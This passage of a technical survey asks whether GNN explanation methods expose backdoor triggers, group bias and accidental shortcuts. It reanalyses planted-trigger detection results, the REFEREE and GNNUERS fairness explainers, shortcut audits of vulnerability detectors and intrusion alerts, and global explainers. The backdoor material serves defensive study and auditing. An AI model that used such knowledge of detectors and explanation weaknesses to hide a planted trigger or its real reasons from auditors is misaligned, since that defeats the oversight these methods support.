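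### How the mix of test graphs affects F1

Beating two weak detectors does not prove much, and F1 scores can be high for reasons unrelated to a detector's skill. If a share $p$ of the test graphs is triggered, a detector that flags every graph has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

We can estimate $p$ from the accuracy figures in the same paper. When the detector requires all seven votes, it flags almost nothing (its F1 scores are between 0.012 and 0.076), so its accuracy is roughly the share of clean graphs in the test. For clean-label attacks this accuracy is 0.129, which implies that about 87% of the test graphs were triggered. Flagging every graph would then give an F1 score of about 0.93, well above the detector's best average of 0.828.

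The last two columns of the next table show the same calculation for the other attacks. These values are derived from the paper's numbers but do not appear in the paper. They are approximate because each of the paper's numbers is an average over many attacks.

| Attack | Seven metrics, best average F1 | Explainability score F1 | XGBD F1 | Implied share of triggered graphs | F1 from flagging everything |
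|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.809 | 0.537 | 0.608 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Clean-label | 0.828 | 0.506 | 0.571 | 87% | 0.93 |
| Motif | 0.744 | 0.286 | 0.193 | 58% | 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.450 | 56% | 0.72 |
| LIN | 0.797 | 0.569 | 0.741 | 48% | 0.65 |
| Adaptive | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.392 | 45% | 0.62 |

Against motif attacks, the detector does about as well as flagging everything. It does clearly better than that against random triggers and LIN, and better by a smaller margin against TRAP and the adaptive attack. The two earlier methods are weak baselines in this comparison. The explainability score does worse than flagging everything against all six attacks, and XGBD does worse against all but LIN.

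Another result in the paper supports the estimate for clean-label attacks. Lowering the threshold for a vote to the median of the clean validation set made each metric flag about half of all clean graphs. Requiring only one vote then flagged nearly every graph and raised the F1 score to 0.933, almost exactly what flagging everything should give. One vote was also the best choice for these attacks at every threshold. The paper attributes this to clean-label triggers being subtle, since they may differ from clean graphs in only one respect. A simpler explanation is that most of the test graphs were triggered, so flagging more of them raised the score.

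The implied shares are also hard to reconcile with the stated set-up, in which 20% of the training graphs were poisoned. If the tests had covered the whole training set, a detector that flagged almost nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.80, rather than 0.129 or 0.55. The test sets must therefore have had a different mix of poisoned and clean graphs.

The attacks were also often weak. In a separate check on the effect of the poisoning rate, clean-label attacks succeeded on only 55% to 57% of triggered inputs and random attacks on 63% to 66%. Many of these triggers were not decisive, so the argument that decisive triggers stand out does not fully apply to them. The paper found that stronger attacks were generally easier to detect, which is consistent with that argument.

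A detector's F1 score depends heavily on the proportion of triggered graphs in the test set. Suppose a detector flags 80% of triggered graphs and 20% of clean ones. If half the test graphs are triggered, its F1 score is 0.80. If only 10% are triggered, as in the XGBD experiments, its F1 score is 0.44, and 69% of the graphs it flags are clean. Its accuracy is 0.80 in both cases.

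## The case that explanations expose unfair reliance on personal attributes

Bias is harder to locate than a backdoor trigger, which sits in a few links that an attacker chose. Bias usually builds up over many links, and it can't be proved from a single prediction because a gap between two groups is measured across all their predictions. An explainer for bias has to trace that gap back to particular links.

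### How neighbours carry the attribute

Linked people tend to be alike (homophily), so a GNN can infer a person's deleted attribute from their neighbours. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that auditing only the input features would not reveal this leak.

Pooling over neighbours can reveal a personal attribute more reliably than anything in the person's own record. Suppose that, in a population with equal numbers of women and men, 60% of women and 40% of men work part-time. Guessing a person's sex from this one feature succeeds 60% of the time. If the model also sees eight friends of the same sex as that person, whose working hours are independent of one another, guessing from the majority of the nine people succeeds 73% of the time. Real friends are not all of one sex, which weakens the effect, but a real model also has many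 more features to pool. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that hubs (nodes with very many links) and triangles of linked nodes spread such signals further.

A small lending example shows how links alone can produce a gap. Four men (M1 to M4) and four women (W1 to W4) apply for loans. Each has a credit score from 0 to 100, and the lender does not record sex. A one-layer GNN averages each applicant's score with their neighbours' scores and approves the loan if the result is at least 50. M1 is linked to M2 and M3, W2 is linked to W1, W3 and W4, and there are no other links.

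| Applicant | Own score | Average with all links | Without W2–W3 and W2–W4 | Without M1–M3 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 |
| M2 | 55 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| M3 | 45 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 45 |
| M4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| W1 | 70 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| W2 | 55 | 43.75 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| W3 | 30 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 |
| W4 | 20 | 37.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Men approved | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
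| Women approved | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| $\Delta_{SP}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

M2 and W2 have the same score, yet M2 gets a loan and W2 does not. Removing W2's links to W3 and W4 halves the statistical parity difference, $\Delta_{SP}$, because W2 now gets a loan too. Removing the link between M1 and M3 brings it to zero, but only because the lender now refuses M3, and no woman is better off. $\Delta_{SP}$ does not distinguish between these two ways of reducing it, so an explainer that looks for links affecting $\Delta_{SP}$ would mark all three links.

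### REFEREE's measure of one node's bias

$\Delta_{SP}$ describes a whole population, whereas a bank manager reviewing one refusal needs to know what that decision contributed. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, propose a measure for this and an explainer built on it, called REFEREE. Let $D$ be the distance between the two groups' distributions of predicted probabilities, and let $D_{\min}(i)$ be the smallest distance that one could reach by changing the prediction for node $i$ alone. The node-level bias is

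$$B_i = D - D_{\min}(i)$$

It is zero if no change to node $i$'s prediction would bring the groups closer together.

The distance $D$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one group's predictions into the other's. Suppose a model gives two men approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and two women 0.6 and 0.4. Counting only the approval probability, each woman is 0.3 below the man she is matched with, so $D$ is 0.3. Raising the 0.4 to 0.9 would leave only the difference between 0.7 and 0.6, and $D$ would fall to 0.05. The node-level bias is therefore 0.25 for the woman at 0.4, and it is 0.15 for the woman at 0.6.

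The man at 0.9 also has a node-level bias of 0.25, since lowering his probability to 0.4 would also close the gap. The measure does not account for who would repay. If the woman at 0.4 is likely to default, her low probability is accurate, but her $B_i$ is still 0.25. "Bias" here means a person's contribution to the group gap, which is not the same as unfair treatment of that person.

### Two explainers trained against each other

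REFEREE gives each node two explanations. Its bias explainer looks for links that would make predictions for the groups differ most if the GNN used only those links to classify the node. Its fairness explainer looks for links that would make them differ least. Both are needed because the links that add the least bias may be irrelevant to the prediction.

Let $W(S)$ be the distance between the groups when the GNN classifies node $i$ from the links in $S$ alone. The main part of the training loss is

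$$L_1 = W(S_{\text{fair}}) - W(S_{\text{bias}})$$

One node's prediction barely moves the distance between two large groups, so the two explainers get similar training signals and tend to settle on similar links. Dong and colleagues therefore add a term $L_2$ that rewards them for choosing different ones. A faithfulness term $L_3$ penalises both explainers if their links no longer lead the GNN to its original label, much as in GNNExplainer. A term $L_4$ limits the number of links. The full loss is

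$$L = L_1 + \alpha L_2 + \beta L_3 + \gamma L_4$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \gamma = 0.0001$ in the experiments. When Dong and colleagues varied $\beta$, low values gave larger reductions in bias and high values gave better accuracy. How strictly the explanation has to respect the original prediction is thus a choice that the auditor makes, and it affects which links REFEREE marks.

The experiments used three datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients, with sex as the sensitive attribute), Recidivism (18,876 defendants released on bail, with race) and Credit Defaulter (30,000 credit card users, with age). For 50 random nodes in each, Dong and colleagues measured how much $B_i$ rose when only the bias explainer's links were kept, and how much it fell when only the fairness explainer's were kept. On German Credit, the average rise was 0.00143 and the average fall 0.00145 when REFEREE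 used GNNExplainer as its base. The corresponding figures were 0.00052 and 0.00034 for GNNExplainer with the same bias objective but without the contrast between two explainers. REFEREE also produced the largest changes on the other two datasets. Since REFEREE is trained to change $B_i$ in these ways, the results mainly show that its search works.

The faithfulness test kept only the marked links and counted how often the GNN still gave the original label. Dong and colleagues call this share "fidelity", although, like infidelity, it tests whether the links are sufficient to produce the label. It was between 84% and 92% for both explainers, about the same as for ordinary GNNExplainer. Two sets of links chosen to have opposite effects on bias can therefore both preserve the label, so the test cannot show which set the model relied on.

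### Removing the links that REFEREE marks

Dong and colleagues removed only the links that were in a node's bias explanation but not in its fairness explanation, because deleting the whole bias explanation would also remove links that the model needs for an accurate prediction. They did this for up to 20% of the clients in German Credit and gave the thinned graph to the GNN. As the share of explained clients grew, both $\Delta_{SP}$ and $\Delta_{EO}$ fell substantially for the whole population, and accuracy fell somewhat. REFEREE reduced the gaps more than the other explainers.

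This is the best evidence that REFEREE's node-by-node explanations contain information about bias in general. However, the comparison did not include deleting links at random, and on this dataset almost any deletion might help. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, the 2021 paper that introduced the three graphs, made them from ordinary tables by linking people with similar records, so the links in German Credit do not represent friendships or payments. Two clients in that graph are linked if their similarity is at least 80% of the maximum. The cut-off is 60% for Recidivism and 70% for Credit Defaulter.

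Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, tested whether these links are useful by comparing a graph convolutional network with a plain neural network that uses each person's features but not the links. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with links | $\Delta_{SP}$ without links | $\Delta_{SP}$ with links |
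|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Recidivism | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 | 11.5 |

On all three datasets the links widen the gap and either barely improve accuracy or reduce it, so the simplest remedy would be to use no graph at all. REFEREE may also have deleted many links. Its budget was 200 links per explanation, so 200 explained clients could in principle account for 40,000 links, and the graph has only 22,242. The explanations of different clients overlap, so the real number is smaller, but the budget does not ensure that few links are deleted. A comparison with the same number of random deletions would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right links.

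### GNNUERS and unequal recommendations

Recommender systems provide a test on links that record real behaviour. In their graphs, the nodes are users and items, and a link means that a user watched, bought or listened to an item. The GNN predicts which missing links are likely and recommends the corresponding items. In *GNNUERS*, Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) look for the existing links that cause one group of users to get better recommendations than another.

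They measure quality by NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) over the top ten recommendations. NDCG gives relevant items less weight the further down the list they appear, then divides the total by that of a perfect list. If a user has only one relevant item, NDCG is 1 when the item comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. Any set of links counts as an explanation if deleting it narrows the gap in average NDCG between the groups. An optimal explanation would close the gap completely, use as few links as possible and leave overall quality about the same. Medda and colleagues do not claim that an optimal explanation always exists.

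GNNUERS searches for such a set as follows:

1. It freezes the trained model's weights and gives every link in the graph an adjustable number that decides whether the link stays.
2. It runs the model on the current graph and computes the loss, which combines the gap between the groups with a penalty for deletions.
3. It adjusts the numbers by gradient descent and deletes any link whose number falls below a threshold. A deleted link cannot come back.
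4. It repeats the last two steps until the gap stops shrinking.

With $S_1$ and $S_2$ as the two groups' average quality and $n$ as the number of changed entries in the adjacency matrix, the loss is

$$L = (S_1 - S_2)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{1+n}$$

NDCG depends on sorting, which has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation. The penalty only weakly discourages large explanations, because the fraction $n/(1+n)$ is 0.99 at 100 changes and rises by less than 0.01 from there to 10,000 changes.

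More importantly for the results, Medda and colleagues switch off the gradient from the worse-served group, because links that help one group may hurt the other. The search then looks only for deletions that lower the quality of recommendations for the better-served group. In the lending example, it would look for M1–M3 and ignore W2's links.

The tests of GNNUERS covered three GNN recommenders (GCMC, LightGCN and NGCF) and four datasets: films from MovieLens, groceries from Ta Feng, music from Last.FM and a small insurance dataset. GNNUERS significantly narrowed the gap between age groups on MovieLens and Ta Feng, in some settings by deleting only 1% of the links. It also narrowed the gap between men and women on MovieLens and Last.FM for all three models. Deleting links at random sometimes narrowed the age gaps, but it narrowed only one of these gaps between men and women. The REFEREE experiment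 lacked this kind of control. On the insurance data, no method consistently reduced the age gap. The significance tests compare 100 random samples of the same users, so they provide little evidence about whether the result would hold for new users.

The figures that Medda and colleagues report, some of which appear below, do not support their conclusion that the worse-served groups suffer only a "negligible" loss.

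| Dataset and attribute | Better-served group | Model | Change in its NDCG | Change for the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, age | Younger | GCMC | −21.6% | −11.6% |
| MovieLens, age | Younger | NGCF | −11.6% | −2.7% |
| MovieLens, sex | Men | GCMC | −24.2% | −14.6% |
| MovieLens, sex | Men | NGCF | −7.8% | −1.8% |
| Ta Feng, age | Older | GCMC | −78.9% | −67.0% |
| Ta Feng, age | Older | NGCF | −28.1% | −10.4% |
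| Last.FM, sex | Women | GCMC | −26.4% | −12.0% |
| Last.FM, sex | Women | NGCF | −12.4% | −0.9% |

In every row, both groups get worse recommendations, and the gap shrinks because the better-served group loses more. GCMC on Ta Feng ends with an NDCG of 0.01 for both age groups, which makes the recommender almost useless and violates the requirement that overall quality stay about the same. A variant that deletes only the better-served group's links does less damage. With NGCF on Last.FM, it made recommendations 4.1% worse for women and 2.5% better for men.

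The deleted links also need interpreting to be useful. One percent of the MovieLens training data is about 7,000 ratings, too many to read one by one, so Medda and colleagues summarise the links by the users they belong to. For NGCF on MovieLens, the links deleted to reduce the gap between the sexes belonged mostly to men, especially men who had watched few films and had little in common with other men. On Ta Feng, they belonged mostly to older customers with long purchase histories. These patterns are suggestive, but Medda and colleagues offer the MovieLens one as a conjecture. Men also make up 72% of MovieLens users, so the model may serve them better because it has more data on them.

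GNNUERS uses the test data's correct answers during its search. This is reasonable for explaining a gap already measured on those data, but a working recommender does not have the answers in advance. Medda and colleagues therefore present GNNUERS as a way to explain unfairness, not to reduce it.

### When a link that widens the gap is a fair reason

Both methods find links that change a group gap, but the graph doesn't show whether the model should have used those links. In the lending example, the numbers and the explanation would be the same whether W2's links meant that she had guaranteed the loans of W3 and W4 or only that the three women were friends. If she had guaranteed the loans, she would owe the money if W3 and W4 defaulted, and a careful lender would take that into account. If they were only friends, refusing W2 because of the links would be much harder to defend.

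Popoola and Sheppard describe fairness research that deals with this by drawing a causal diagram and deciding which paths from the attribute to the decision are admissible. An auditor could allow the path through guaranteed debts and block the one through friendships. Someone has to make that judgement before the explainer's output can count as evidence of discrimination. $\Delta_{EO}$ helps a little because it compares only people who merit the favourable decision, but REFEREE's $B_i$ doesn't take into account who merits it.

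Real social links often carry useful information. Qian and colleagues also tested two samples of the social network Pokec, where using the links raised accuracy by 4.2 and 2.7 percentage points but widened $\Delta_{SP}$ by 2.0 and 1.3. In a dataset of NBA basketball players, using the links raised accuracy by 4.7 points and reduced the average gap from 4.0 to 2.0. An auditor who treated every link that widens the gap as a defect would lose some of this accuracy.

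The opposite error is also possible. A model might penalise women in one part of the graph and men in another, so that the two effects cancel out. There would be no group gap to explain, and nothing would lead either method to mark the links, even though the model relied on sex in both places. Both methods also need each person's group to compute a gap, so a lender that has never recorded sex cannot run them, even if its model infers sex from the neighbours.

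### Later work

Follow-up research adds links instead of deleting them. *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) adds links for the worse-served users, which should improve their recommendations rather than worsen everyone else's. It uses validation data to choose the links, so it does not need the test answers. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, tested this approach on 11 GNN recommenders and five datasets and found it consistently effective for accurate models and large datasets. The method cannot be applied directly to two of the 11, which use the graph only in training, so changing it afterwards does not affect their recommendations. All five authors also wrote GNNUERS, so this is not an independent check.

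Other researchers have extended the idea of adding links. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, select new links that make a graph's structure fairer across several tasks. *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (2026) adds links for one user at a time and checks whether that user's recommendations improve. Neither paper tests whether the links that REFEREE or GNNUERS marked were the right ones. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026), a reproducibility study, describes the wider evidence on counterfactual explanations for recommenders as fragmented and hard to compare.

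REFEREE and GNNUERS remain the standard references, and Popoola and Sheppard's survey lists them with BIND as the main methods for explaining bias in graphs. BIND, presented by Dong, Wang and colleagues in *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (2022), traces bias to training nodes. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no explanation produced after training can certify a model as fair, partly because a model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide a sensitive attribute.

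*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) generated graphs for link prediction and found that structural features other than homophily affected fairness even when homophily stayed constant. An auditor who only counts links within and between groups could therefore miss some sources of unfairness. This supports using explainers that test how links affect the model's output.

The method of Lu, Tian and colleagues is evidence against this case. It identifies bias-prone links from homophily, hubs and triangles, then weakens or drops them during message passing, without explaining any prediction. If a simple rule like this narrowed the gap as much as REFEREE's deletions for the same loss of accuracy, a lender would not need an explainer to decide which links to cut. A loan officer might still want an explainer to see which links had counted against a particular applicant.

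## The case that explanations expose accidental shortcuts in working systems

An auditor looking for an accidental shortcut has no attacker or sensitive attribute to guide the search. They have to notice that the reasons given for a model's predictions look wrong, then show that the model depends on them.

Ying and colleagues write that explanations allow practitioners to "identify and correct systematic patterns of mistakes" before deploying a model, but none of the experiments in the main text of their GNNExplainer paper starts with a faulty model. A well-trained model ought to use the patterns planted in the synthetic graphs, so recovering them does not show that GNNExplainer can expose a model that predicts for the wrong reasons. Evidence for the debugging claim has to come from models trained on real tasks.

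### GNNs that look for vulnerabilities in code

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) examined three GNNs that classify source code as vulnerable or safe. The nodes of a code graph are elements such as function calls and variables. Syntax links record the code's grammar, such as that a call contains an argument. Control-flow links record the order in which statements run, and data-flow links record where a variable's value goes. Many security flaws involve flow, as when an attacker's input reaches a sensitive function without being checked.

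| Model | Source of the code | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | FFmpeg and Qemu (C) | 55.7% | 0.69 |
| ReVeal | Chromium and Debian (C and C++) | 84.7% | 0.58 |
| BGNN4VD | Projects such as Tomcat and Struts (Java) | 88.1% | 0.87 |

These are research models that Ganz and colleagues rebuilt and trained themselves, though on code from widely used software. Devign had learned very little. Half of its examples are vulnerable, so flagging every one as vulnerable would give an F1 score of 0.67.

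The study compared twelve explainers. Nine are general methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and CAM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and CAM scores nodes by their last-layer representations, weighted by how strongly these count towards the predicted class. The other three, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Graph-LRP, were designed for GNNs. Graph-LRP traces a prediction back along walks through the graph. Ganz and colleagues converted all the scores to node scores and judged the explainers by six criteria.

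| Criterion | How Ganz and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Fall in the model's accuracy after deleting the top-ranked nodes |
| Structural robustness | Overlap of the top-ranked nodes before and after deleting random links |
| Contrastivity | Difference in the types of top-ranked nodes between vulnerable and safe code |
| Sparsity | How many nodes have scores close to zero |
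| Stability | Variation over five runs |
| Efficiency | Seconds per graph |

Descriptive accuracy matters most for finding shortcuts because it tests the explanation on the model, much as fidelity does. The next table summarises descriptive accuracy when between 1% and 75% of the nodes are deleted. Higher values are better, and the first row shows the result of scoring nodes at random.

| Explainer | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
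|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Graph-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

None of the twelve explainers beat random scores on all three models. Only CAM beat them on ReVeal, and it did worse than random on BGNN4VD. An auditor who picked one explainer in advance could easily have gotten a poor description of the model.

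Deleting fewer than 10% of the nodes, starting with those SmoothGrad ranked highest, reduced BGNN4VD almost to guessing, so these nodes clearly mattered to its predictions. Yet the links SmoothGrad ranked highest were syntax links, in both vulnerable and safe code. PGExplainer gave more weight to data flow, as a security expert would expect, but deleting its top-ranked nodes reduced the model's performance less.

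Ganz and colleagues saw similar patterns with several explainers and suggest that the GNNs may have learned artefacts of the datasets instead of vulnerabilities. This is the closest the study comes to exposing a shortcut, and they call it only a hint. They did not identify the artefact or test the models on code without it.

The Java data may contain an artefact that the paper does not discuss. Each of the 1,000 vulnerable examples merges all the files changed in a security fix into one graph, as they stood before the fix. The non-vulnerable examples are 500 merged graphs from after a fix and 500 randomly chosen files, apparently unmerged. A model that learned only to tell merged graphs from single files would be right 75% of the time. BGNN4VD was right 88% of the time, so it learned more than this, but part of its accuracy could come from the size or shape of the graphs. An explainer that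 looks for a few important nodes is poorly suited to finding this shortcut, because size is a property of the whole graph.

One follow-up test shows that an apparent shortcut can be a false alarm. Many explainers gave high scores to the root nodes at the top of the syntax tree, which contain nothing useful to a security expert. When Ganz and colleagues removed these nodes, accuracy fell by only 8% for BGNN4VD and 5% for ReVeal, and not at all for Devign. They concluded that the explainers gave the root nodes more weight than the models did, probably because a root node collects the relevance of everything beneath it. A similar deletion test for syntax links would have strengthened their suspicion about artefacts.

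The study recommends GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, since their explanations are sparser and concentrate on more meaningful links. That is reasonable for an expert who trusts the model and wants to find the flaw in the code, but it could be the wrong choice for someone checking the model itself. An explainer that marks sensible-looking code will hide a model's reliance on an artefact.

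Explanations can still help with individual findings. BGNN4VD flagged CVE-2019-18394, a flaw in the OpenFire chat server that let an outsider make the server send requests to an address of their choice. SmoothGrad's top-ranked nodes traced the path from the incoming request, through the host name it supplied, to the function that used the name without checking it. Ganz and colleagues propose using such subgraphs to write detection rules or guide further testing. But this is a single example, and they did not ask security experts to judge the explanations.

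### Intrusion alerts

Some intrusion detection systems apply GNNs to provenance graphs, which record what happened on a computer. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and a link might show that a process read a file. *ORTHRUS*, which presents one such detector, notes that industry has been reluctant to adopt these systems despite their high reported accuracy, and attributes this to the effort needed to investigate their alerts. According to *ORTHRUS*, earlier detectors often produce large amounts of output unrelated to any attack, which exhausts the analysts who have to check it.

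*Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features* (2023) presents ProvExplainer, a system meant to make the alerts easier to understand. It trains a simpler, explainable model to copy the GNN's decisions using structural features of the graph that are meaningful to analysts. An analyst can then see which features led the simpler model to the same decision.

With this design, an analyst can discover a shortcut only if one of the simpler model's features captures it. Suppose all the malware in the training data was recorded on one machine, and the GNN learned to recognise a background process on that machine. If no feature describes the process, the simpler model has to copy the GNN's decisions using other features that correlate with the process. The analyst would see a plausible explanation that agrees with the GNN on most inputs but omits the GNN's actual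 reason.

The paper's scoring can also penalize a correct explanation. It uses fidelity, precision and recall, and a graph distance. Precision and recall require a list of correct answers, such as the processes and files known to belong to an attack. An explainer that correctly reported the model's reliance on the background process would lose precision, because the process is not part of the attack. The same explanation would score well on fidelity, because removing the process would change the prediction. A disagreement between the two kinds of score may mean that the explainer made a mistake or that the model is using a shortcut, and averaging the scores would hide the disagreement.

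*PROVEX* (2025), a graduate project at the Rochester Institute of Technology, also explains provenance-based alerts. Its stated aim is to increase analysts' trust, which is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. Testing whether explanations help analysts find shortcuts would require giving them some models with a known shortcut and some without, then counting how often they told the two kinds apart.

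### Looking for a shortcut across many inputs

A single odd explanation is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the explainer may be wrong or the input unusual. A shortcut affects many predictions in the same way, so one can also look for it across a whole class. Ying and colleagues proposed doing this with GNNExplainer. They pick a typical node of the class, align the explanations of other nodes with its explanation, and use the median of the aligned explanations as a prototype. Alignment is the difficult step, because optimal graph matching is hard and nodes of the same class can have quite different neighbourhoods.

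In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues examine individual neurons inside the model. In a GNN, a neuron is one position in the list of numbers that represents each node. The method checks whether a neuron is active on exactly the nodes that fit a simple description, such as "is next to an oxygen atom" or "has more than five links". It searches for these descriptions by combining basic ones from a list with "and", "or" and "not".

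Let $T$ be the set of nodes on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, and $C$ the set of nodes that fit the description. The score is

$$\frac{|C \cap T|}{|C \cup T|} \times \text{(share of the neuron's activation that falls on } C\text{)}$$

and the search looks for the description with the highest average over the training graphs. If a neuron is active on 10 nodes, a description fits 12 and they have 9 in common, the first factor is 9/13, or 0.69. If those 9 nodes hold 95% of the activation, the score is 0.66.

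The clearest result comes from IMDB-Binary, a dataset in which each graph shows which actors appeared together in films and the model has to tell action from romance. Almost all the active neurons responded to how many links a node had, and many matched their descriptions perfectly. A neuron active on nodes with at most seven links was strong evidence for action, while one active on nodes with at most five was strong evidence for romance. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that the model distinguishes the genres by subtle differences in the size of small groups of actors.

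The paper does not call this a shortcut, but it looks like one. The numbers of links depend partly on how many actors the database lists for each film, which has nothing to do with genre. The model would probably do badly on data from a source with longer cast lists, though the paper does not test this. The graphs contain no information about plots, so the model had little to learn from besides the numbers of links.

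The method has two weaknesses for an audit. It can describe a neuron only by using the basic descriptions on its list, so someone has to think of the relevant property beforehand. Its descriptions also fitted only partly, with scores of around 0.5, for the neurons that mattered most to the predictions on MUTAG and a dataset of Reddit discussions. The search is therefore better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at ruling one out.

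Global counterfactuals do not require access to the neurons. Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, look for a small set of graphs that the model puts in the desired class and that lie close to as many graphs in the undesired class as possible. If the same change turns hundreds of "inactive" molecules into "active" ones, it reveals something about the model's general rule. The distance $d$ between two graphs is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by their total number of nodes and links. For a set $\mathbb{C}$ of counterfactual graphs and a set $\mathbb{G}$ of inputs,

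$$\text{coverage}(\mathbb{C}) = \frac{\big|\{G \in \mathbb{G} : \min_{C \in \mathbb{C}} d(G, C) \le \theta\}\big|}{|\mathbb{G}|}$$

With $\theta = 0.1$, two molecules of average size for the AIDS dataset (16 atoms and 16 bonds each) count as close if they are at most six edits apart.

The method, GCFExplainer, explores possible edits with a random walk that starts from the input graphs. The walk favours graphs that the model puts in the desired class with high probability and that cover many inputs, and it tends to return to counterfactuals it has already visited. GCFExplainer then takes the most visited counterfactuals and repeatedly picks the one that adds most to the coverage. The table compares the coverage of ten graphs chosen this way with that of ten real graphs from the desired class, and of ten graphs chosen from the output of the better of two explainers that treat each input separately.

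| Dataset | Real graphs | Better single-input explainer | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 16.5% | 17.6% | 27.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 29.0% | 32.0% | 37.1% |
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 0.4% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Proteins | 8.5% | 8.7% | 10.9% |

In an example from the AIDS dataset, one counterfactual graph covered four inactive molecules, all ketones or ethers. The counterfactual was an aldehyde, which differs from them in how the carbon atom next to the oxygen is connected. Explaining the molecules one at a time had produced a different pair of deleted bonds for each, with no visible pattern. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that aldehydes block an enzyme that HIV needs, so the model's rule may reflect real chemistry. If the counterfactual had added an atom with no plausible effect on the virus, an auditor would have had a shortcut to investigate.

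The coverage on the AIDS dataset is a reason for caution. Ten real active molecules were close to only 0.4% of the inactive ones, while GCFExplainer's ten graphs were close to 14.7%. So the model classifies some graphs as active even though they are much closer to inactive molecules than real active molecules are. It may have learned too loose a rule, or the edited graphs may be so unlike real molecules that its predictions for them mean little. Ten graphs also leave 63% to 89% of the inputs uncovered, depending on the dataset, so a shortcut that affects a minority of cases could go unnoticed.

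More recent methods describe a class in other ways. GraphTrail, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, expresses a model's behaviour as a logical formula over subgraphs. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *GnnXemplar* that looking for recurring subgraphs fails in large real-world graphs, where exact repetition is rare and nodes have many features. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) point out in *GRAFT* that existing class-level explainers deal with structure, and propose profiles of the most important node features for each class. If a bank's model relied on an irrelevant account code, for example, a search for recurring subgraphs would miss it.

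### What access an audit needs

The choice of method often depends on what the model's owner is willing to share.

| Access | Methods it permits |
|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs that the auditor chooses | SubgraphX, GCFExplainer, a simpler model trained to copy the GNN |
| Gradients as well | GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, E-SAGE |
| Internal representations as well | PGExplainer, CAM |
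| Internal representations, final-layer weights and training graphs | Concept search over neurons |
| Training data, even without the deployed model | XGBD |
| Gradients and a clean validation set | Explainability score, seven-metric detector |

Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any message-passing design. But it needs the model's gradients, so an auditor who can only submit graphs and read the predictions cannot run it as published.

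To audit a model through its outputs, the auditor also needs permission to submit many altered graphs. GCFExplainer's random walk takes 50,000 steps, and even a faster variant considers up to 10,000 edited graphs per step. For molecules, this only requires computing time. In a bank's payment network, all the accounts belong to one graph, so the bank would have to provide a copy in which the auditor can add and remove payments.

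A clean validation set helps less with accidental shortcuts than with backdoors. An attacker inserts a trigger into some graphs, so others from the same source can be free of it. An accidental shortcut usually comes from the data collection itself, so a validation set collected the same way will contain it too. A detector that looks for departures from that set would then not flag the shortcut. The auditor needs data from a different source, such as malware recorded on other machines, to see whether the model's accuracy falls.

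There is even less evidence from real tasks that explanations expose deliberate backdoors. In the detection experiments with XGBD, E-SAGE and the seven metrics, researchers planted the triggers themselves. Ganz and colleagues report no planted behaviour in the models they examined, and *Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features* excludes poisoned training data from its scope. Neither study documents an explanation exposing a backdoor in a production GNN.

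## The case that explanations can misreport what the model relies on

The detectors and audits described so far depend on the accuracy of the explanations they use. Sceptics argue that an explanation can score well on the faithfulness metrics an auditor might use to check it, such as fidelity or infidelity, and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. Their best evidence comes from self-explainable GNNs, whose explanations one might expect to be the most reliable because they are part of the model.

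### Signalling through the subgraph

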